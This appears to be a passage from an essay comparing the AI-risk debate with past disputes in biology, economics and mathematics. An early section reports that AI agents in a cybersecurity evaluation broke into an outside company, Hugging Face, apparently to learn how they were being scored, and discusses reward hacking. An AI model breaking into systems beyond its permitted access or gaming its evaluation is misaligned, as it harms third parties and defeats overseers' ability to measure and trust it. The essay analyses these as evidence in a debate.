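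Neither group moved much towards the other. The institute estimated that answering one of the best questions would close the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about 1 point. However, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm, such as a large fall in population, within the next thousand years. Someone discussing the work on Astral Codex Ten objected to describing the sceptics as people who see no risk.

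This result fits Kokotajlo's point about symmetry. The groups' forecasts for this century differed enormously, but few events before 2030 would help much to show which group was right. If so, the sceptics can't test their 0.12 percent forecast in the near term any better than the concerned group can test its 20 percent. The study was small, though, and better questions may exist. It also did not test the view in the book, since Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than the concerned group's median.

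### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined in. They seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

Both arguments can accommodate this incident. According to the book, training gave the agents aims that their developers never intended, and they attacked an outside company because doing so was useful. According to the essay, they were AIs in the middle of the range, like Microsoft, able to cause trouble but not to take over, and the developers could learn from the incident. The essay lists *reward hacking*, getting a high score by means the developers did not intend, among the most plausible risks. But it does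 not say how serious an incident would have to be to change its authors' minds. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented earlier misbehaviour as support for their theory, so they could hardly treat this incident as neutral. Still, a list of past cases does not tell readers how much another one should count, or what a year without one would mean.

The rules of probability require an answer to the second question. If an incident would make someone more confident, its absence has to make them less so. Take a person who gives ruin 80 percent, thinks there is a 20 percent chance of such an incident in the coming year, and would go up to 90 percent if it happened. After a quiet year, that person must go down to

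(0.80 − 0.20 × 0.90) / 0.80 = 77.5 percent.

The same applies to Barnett and his colleagues. If they count an attack that developers detect and contain as evidence that step-by-step improvement works, they have to count an attack that developers fail to contain as evidence that it doesn't.

Future incidents could be a better test if both sides said beforehand what they expected. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that developers make AI safer by finding problems and fixing them, so they should expect attacks like this one to become rarer as the fixes accumulate. If attacks became more frequent as AIs grew more capable, that would count against their view. A fall would be harder to interpret. Yudkowsky has said that companies may well get the problem of chatbots feeding users' delusions under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If he would say the same about attacks,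 a fall in their number would not change his mind, and he would need to say what other evidence would.

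## How similar disputes went in biology, economics and mathematics

The dispute about AI is still unresolved, but biologists, economists and number theorists have had similar ones. In each, somebody put forward an informal idea, other people made it exact, and the two sides then disagreed about whether it was still the same idea. Some of these disputes began more than fifty years ago, long enough to see how they turned out.

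### The handicap principle

Darwin thought that peacocks' long tails lasted, despite making the birds slower and easier to see, because peahens preferred them, but he never explained the preference. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that the tail attracts peahens because it is a burden, or "handicap". He described it as a test of strength. A weak male with a long tail soon dies, so a long-tailed male who is still alive is probably strong. If signals were not a burden, Zahavi argued, weak males would fake them and females would learn to ignore them. He came to believe that this principle explained all biological signals, including those between cells in the same body.

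*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) tells the history of the idea and argues that biologists should give it up. Richard Dawkins, an early critic, objected that the principle implied selection should produce males with only one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith, another early critic, who had helped bring game theory into biology, made the subtler objection that a peahen's sons may inherit the burden along with the good genes.

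Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that half of all males are strong. Without a long tail, a strong male survives to breed with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, so two thirds of the survivors are strong. With a long tail, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, and 86 percent of the survivors are strong. The tail is therefore a good sign of quality. But if sons inherit their fathers' strength and tail length, a peahen who chooses a long-tailed male can expect 53 percent of her sons to survive, compared with 67 percent if she chooses a short-tailed one.

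Other numbers would reverse the comparison, and Maynard Smith recognized that words alone could not settle the matter. Three early models tested Zahavi's idea. In the first, any advantage that choosy females gained soon disappeared. In Maynard Smith's model, daughters could inherit their father's quality without his ornament, which should have helped, but the idea failed there and in the third model too. Most biologists concluded that the reasoning was flawed.

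Zahavi answered in 1977 with a two-page letter. He complained that his critics had relied on "simple mathematical models", and suggested that males might adjust their display to their condition, which those models had left out. They might do so because the same display is less of a burden to a strong male than to a weak one. The signal could then work "with very small cost". He did not explain how this was related to his original principle.

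In 1990 Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, published a model in which each male knows his own quality and chooses how much to advertise, while females can judge him only by his advertising. Advertising harms a weak male more than a strong one. Grafen found an equilibrium (a state in which no animal can do better by changing its behaviour) where better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. "Zahavi's major claims for the handicap principle are thus vindicated", he wrote. Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting, Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*, and the principle went into most textbooks on animal behaviour.

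Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen modelled the 1977 letter, not the handicap principle. The two differ in what keeps the signal honest. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, a male displays if he gains more from being taken for a strong male than he loses by displaying.

| Situation | Strong male | Weak male | Who displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moderate cost for all | gains 10, pays 5 | gains 10, pays 5 | Both |
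| Same high cost for all | gains 10, pays 12 | gains 10, pays 12 | Neither |
| Cost depends on quality | gains 10, pays 4 | gains 10, pays 12 | Only the strong |
| Cost depends on quality, and is zero for the strong | gains 10, pays 0 | gains 10, pays 12 | Only the strong |
| Benefit depends on quality | gains 10, pays 5 | gains 3, pays 5 | Only the strong |

If displaying has the same moderate cost for every male, they all display and the females learn nothing, so a costly signal need not be honest. If displaying costs strong males nothing but weak males a lot, the signal is honest even though it costs its senders nothing, because a weak male would lose by copying it. The last row shows that a difference in benefit can also keep a signal honest. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging can be an honest sign of hunger even if it costs both chicks the same.

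Grafen's equations require the *marginal* cost of advertising, the extra cost of a slightly larger display, to be higher for weak males, but they do not determine the total cost to an honest male. According to Penn and Számadó, Grafen's signals were costly because he had separately assumed that the worst males have no advertising costs. That assumption may be realistic, but without it an honest signal can have zero cost. They also point out that Zahavi thought honest signals had to be wasteful, while males in Grafen's model advertise only as much as benefits them.

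The model also left Maynard Smith's original objection unanswered. In a companion paper on the genetics, Grafen assumed that a male's quality comes from his environment, so his sons can't inherit it. Nöldeke and Samuelson later built a model in which females could bear part of the burden of the male's display, and found an honest equilibrium only if the females bore none of it.

Grafen had some grounds for his reading of Zahavi. He thought there were signs in Zahavi's papers that Zahavi mainly had in mind what Grafen took him to mean. One is the 1977 letter. Zahavi had also written that a reliable signal is "more costly to a cheater than to an honest individual", which nearly describes the table's third row. Even the 1975 test relied on the assumption that a long tail does more harm to weak males. So Grafen modelled something Zahavi believed, but he was wrong to say that the result also supported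 the claim about waste.

Zahavi never said which of his ideas the model captured. In their 1997 book, he and Avishag Zahavi described Grafen's work in a single sentence, as proof that the principle is sound. They continued to argue that signals evolve by a special "signal selection" that favours waste, which no model supports.

Theorists had shown by 2001 that a cost to the honest signaller is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Yet researchers still cite Zahavi and Grafen together for the opposite view, which Penn and Számadó attribute partly to the eminence of the people who endorsed that view in 1990. Honest signals may also be less common than Zahavi or Grafen thought. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in a simple signalling game that allowed both handicap signals and partly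 honest ones, and found that the partly honest ones were far more likely to evolve.

### High development theory

In the 1940s and 1950s, economists including Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Albert Hirschman tried to explain why poor countries stay poor. One of their main ideas was that modern industries depend on each other for customers, so a factory that would fail alone might succeed if many others opened at the same time. The economist Paul Krugman calls this work "high development theory".

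An invented country of 1,000 workers shows how the idea works. The workers produce ten kinds of goods and spend their income equally on all ten. A person working by hand makes one unit a day and sells it for $1. A factory needs 30 workers before it can produce anything, plus half a worker for each unit, and it has to pay $1.30 a day to attract people. If only one factory opens, it can sell about 100 units a day. It needs 80 workers and pays them $104, so it loses money. If a factory opens for each of the ten goods, each employs 100 workers and makes 140 units. Workers and owners then have $1,400 a day to spend, enough to buy everything. Each factory takes in $140 and pays $130 in wages, so it makes a profit. The country can therefore stay poor even though it has everything it needs to be richer.

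Nobody managed to turn this into an accepted model at the time, because it involved *increasing returns*, meaning that a factory's average cost falls as it produces more. Economists' standard models assumed perfect competition, where firms are small and the price equals the cost of making one more unit. In the example that cost is 65 cents, and a factory that charged 65 cents could never pay its first 30 workers. Economists had no manageable way to describe competition between firms like these, and by the 1970s they expected a serious idea to come with a model. According to Krugman (1992), high development theory came to seem "not so much wrong as incomprehensible".

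*Development, Geography, and Economic Theory* (Krugman, 1997) opens with a parable about European maps of Africa. Early mapmakers filled the interior of the continent with details they had heard from travellers, such as a vast river six days south of the desert. Many of these details were confused or wrong, but some were right. Later mapmakers accepted only what reliable observers had visited with sextants and compasses. Their coastlines were much better, but they left the interior empty. Explorers had mapped it properly by the end of the nineteenth century, but in the meantime better technique had led to the loss of some knowledge. Krugman thinks the same thing happened in economics between the 1940s and the 1970s.

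Hirschman did not try to supply a model. When the World Bank invited ten pioneers of development economics to look back on their early work, he recalled having once said that arriving in Colombia as an adviser without theoretical preconceptions had been an advantage. He also explained the field's decline differently, blaming attacks by orthodox economists who thought its policies wasted resources and by neo-Marxists who thought they kept poor countries dependent. Krugman admires Hirschman's best-known book, *The Strategy of Economic Development*, but does not think it helped the field. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, he calls Hirschman's strategy an "understandable but wrong response" to the crisis.

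From the late 1970s, economists found workable ways to model competition under increasing returns, which they first used to study industries, trade and growth. In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a formal model of industries that succeed only together. The ten-factory example is a simplified version of that model. With the model, people who had found the old idea incomprehensible could see exactly what it assumed.

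Krugman has a stake in this account because he helped develop the new methods, and he says he knows little of Hirschman's other work. His account is also compatible with Hirschman's explanation, because an idea may lose favour both for lack of a model and because people dislike the policies it supports. The model shows only that the idea is coherent. Whether it explains a real country's poverty depends on evidence about that country. Krugman also acknowledges that governments have used development economics to justify some highly destructive policies.

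### The Coase theorem

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase published "The Problem of Social Cost", about what the law should do when one person's business harms another's. Most economists at the time thought the government should stop or tax whoever did the harm. Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* describes his example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Coase pointed out that even if the rancher is not liable for the damage, the farmer can pay him to keep fewer cattle, provided that reaching an agreement costs nothing.

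The Cato Institute's *Economists and Accountants* illustrates the point with a factory that earns $1 million a year and pollutes the air around a hotel, which costs the hotel $2 million of the $5 million it could otherwise earn. The factory closes whichever business holds the legal right, and the law determines only who bears the loss. If the hotel owns the right to clean air, the factory can't afford to buy it. If the factory owns the right to pollute, the hotel will pay it between $1 million and $2 million to close.

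George Stigler, an economist at Chicago, turned this reasoning into a general proposition in his 1966 textbook and named it the Coase theorem. In Stigler's version, private and social costs are equal under perfect competition. Others restated it with different conditions. Medema's (2020) review gives a two-part version. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, resources will go to an efficient use whoever holds the rights at the start. If people's wealth also doesn't affect how they value the thing at stake, the use will be the same whoever holds the rights. The extra condition matters because owning a right makes people richer. A family that owns the right to a quiet street might refuse any sum a factory could offer, even though the family could never have afforded to buy the quiet from the factory.

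In 1988 Coase objected to people calling a world without transaction costs (the costs of finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing an agreement) a "Coasian world". He wrote that nothing could be further from the truth, because it was the world economists' own theories assumed and "one which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave."

The example of the factory and the hotel shows why he wanted them to leave it. The two can gain at most $1 million from a deal, the difference between the hotel's loss and the factory's profit. Now suppose the pollution affects three hundred small hotels instead of one, and getting them all to agree would cost more than $1 million, so there is no deal. If the hotels own the right to clean air, the factory closes and the businesses earn $5 million between them. If the factory owns the right to pollute, it stays open and they earn $4 million. How judges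 and legislators assign the rights therefore matters a great deal, because it now determines whether the factory stays open as well as who pays.

Coase objected to people treating the Coase theorem as his conclusion, not to its reasoning. He readily stated the theorem when asked in *Looking for Results*, an interview with Reason. His original article supports his complaint. Pollock notes in *Coase on Being Misunderstood* that the case of free bargaining comes near the beginning and only leads up to the main question of what to do when bargaining isn't possible. An article on VoxEU places the start of the real argument at section VI. Medema agrees that Coase did not intend to offer a theorem and did not consider this proposition his central insight.

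Stigler's version therefore captures one step of the article. Someone who proves that the theorem fails under certain conditions has learned something about that step. But many critics complained that real bargaining is never free, as if Coase had overlooked this. *The Real Coase Theorems* replies that Coase described a world without transaction costs to show the strange implications of other economists' assumptions.

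Economists still teach the theorem as Coase's, although he spent much of his career complaining about "blackboard economics". According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Swimming Against the Current*, he used the term for theoretical games that bore no relation to the real world.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Multiplying together the different primes that divide a, b or c gives a number r. For 4 + 7 = 11, r is 2 × 7 × 11, or 154, which is larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, r is 2 × 3, or 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that cases like the second are rare, in the sense that for any exponent k greater than 1, only finitely many sums have c larger than rᵏ. Many other statements about whole numbers would follow from it.

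In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using a new theory, *inter-universal Teichmüller theory* or IUT. Most experts who tried to read them gave up. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics at Columbia University, explained why in a December 2017 post, *Latest on abc*. The proof depends on an inequality, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which follows from Theorem 3.11. That theorem takes five and a half pages to state, and its proof consists of little more than the statement that everything follows immediately from the definitions. Checking this means working through nearly 500 pages of definitions. Although the papers are mathematics, most number theorists found the argument as hard to pin down as an informal one.

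Mochizuki's own simplified account gives some idea of what is at stake. It concerns a quantity called the *height*, which measures roughly how large the numbers are that describe a mathematical object. IUT links two copies of a number system in such a way that a height h in one corresponds to N times h in the other. The theory is then supposed to establish that the two heights are nevertheless equal, apart from a small error. If the error is at most C, we have

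N · h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C / (N − 1).

For example, if N = 10 and C = 18, h could be at most 2. Mochizuki needs a limit of this kind on the heights of certain curves to prove the abc conjecture.

Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent a week with Mochizuki in March 2018 and then wrote a manuscript that restated the disputed step in a much simpler form. They treated many objects as identical that Mochizuki keeps as separate copies, because they could not see that the difference mattered. They argued that matching up the copies consistently requires dropping the factor N from the inequality above. That leaves h ≤ h + C, which is true of every h and so places no limit on it. They concluded that the argument for Corollary 3.12 has a gap that no small change could repair.

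Mochizuki replied that the simplification is illegitimate because the theory depends on keeping the copies apart. The map that links them resembles raising every number to the power N. This preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. With N = 2, for example, (1 + 2)² is 9, while 1² + 2² is 5. The two copies therefore share multiplication but not addition, and treating them as a single number system loses the distinction the proof relies on. Mochizuki's 2025 *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* still devotes a section to "issues of identification", which he counts among his critics' misunderstandings.

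Mochizuki is right that a simplification can destroy a proof. His critics want to see the exact point where keeping the copies separate changes the result, and he has not convinced many of them that he has shown it. Thurston described how mathematicians pass on ideas through conversation, but that has not worked here. Woit wrote in 2017 that the few people close to Mochizuki who claimed to understand the proof had had little success in explaining it to others.

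Publication did little to settle the dispute. In April 2020 two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that a Kyoto journal, of which he is chief editor, would publish the papers. Woit's post of that month, also called *Latest on abc*, quotes Scholze as saying that his judgment "has not changed in any way", and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya as saying that opinion in the field had changed little since 2018. *Eine neue Geometrie*, a recent report from Kyoto in the German magazine Spektrum, found that most mathematicians still regard the conjecture as open and IUT as flawed, and that hardly any expert will discuss it with journalists. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to get people in the wider field working together again.

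Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture*, defending a proof that draws on Mochizuki's papers and on Joshi's own theory. Joshi thinks Mochizuki was right that there are many distinct versions of arithmetic to compare, but that Mochizuki's papers have no effective way of producing them and the new theory provides one.

The latest hope is to have a computer check the proof in Lean. In Japan, the ZEN Mathematics Center has started a project to verify IUT this way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that already have a formal proof, checked down to the foundations of mathematics.

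Mochizuki has also begun formalizing IUT, but mainly for a different reason. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he writes that the theory's logic is rather simple, so confirming it is not his main concern. He wants a precise record that is "immune to false misinterpretations". The first of his five planned stages is to formalize the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. By April 2026 his group had written skeletal code for the last part of that step, but he did not consider it ready to make public.

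What such code would establish depends on how much of the proof it covers. If it assumes some version of Theorem 3.11 and derives the corollary, it will show that the corollary follows from *that* version. Critics could then ask whether that version is true, and Mochizuki says the first stage mostly shows that the interesting part is the second stage, proving Theorem 3.11. Scholze and Stix's objection might then apply to that proof instead.

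A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would be much stronger evidence, because the conjecture is short enough for anyone in the field to compare the formal statement with the original. The proof would still need checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and says that in many recent cases nobody has done this systematically. But a proof that passed the tests would settle the conjecture, whatever people thought of IUT.

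A Lean proof of abc might not settle whether Mochizuki had proved the conjecture in 2012. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares a recent AI-written proof of that theorem with the papers it was based on. The proof follows the same broad strategy and establishes the theorem, but some of its intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers or use different definitions. A Lean proof of abc could also differ from Mochizuki's papers in these ways. His critics could then say that the Lean proof had filled a gap in his papers, and he could still deny that there had been one.

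### What settled each dispute

Coase's dispute was the easiest to settle because it was about what a published article said, and anyone could check by reading on to section VI. In development economics, the question was whether an idea could be stated exactly at all. A working model showed that it could, so nobody had to decide what Hirschman had really meant.

The dispute over the handicap principle took much longer to settle because biologists mixed up two questions. The first was whether honest signals can evolve among animals that would gain by cheating, which Grafen's model helped to answer. The second was whether the cost of signals keeps them honest. Theorists answered that by changing one assumption at a time, as in the table, until they found the one that honesty depended on. Number theorists would like to do the same with the copies in IUT, but the two sides disagree about what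 happens if they remove the distinction between the copies.

These cases can't show how often the originator turns out to be right, because they are well known for their long disputes or surprising endings. There is no long dispute to write about when a formal version satisfies nearly everyone, as Turing's account of computability did, and nobody can tell the story of an idea, as Krugman did, if it disappears for lack of a model and is never rediscovered. Even a random sample of four would be far too small. If the originator had been right in two of the four, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent.

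It is also unclear how to classify each case. In 1980 the handicap principle looked like an informal idea that mathematics had refuted, but by 1995 mathematics seemed to have saved it. Penn and Számadó would now count it as a mistaken idea that survived because people attached its name to a better one.
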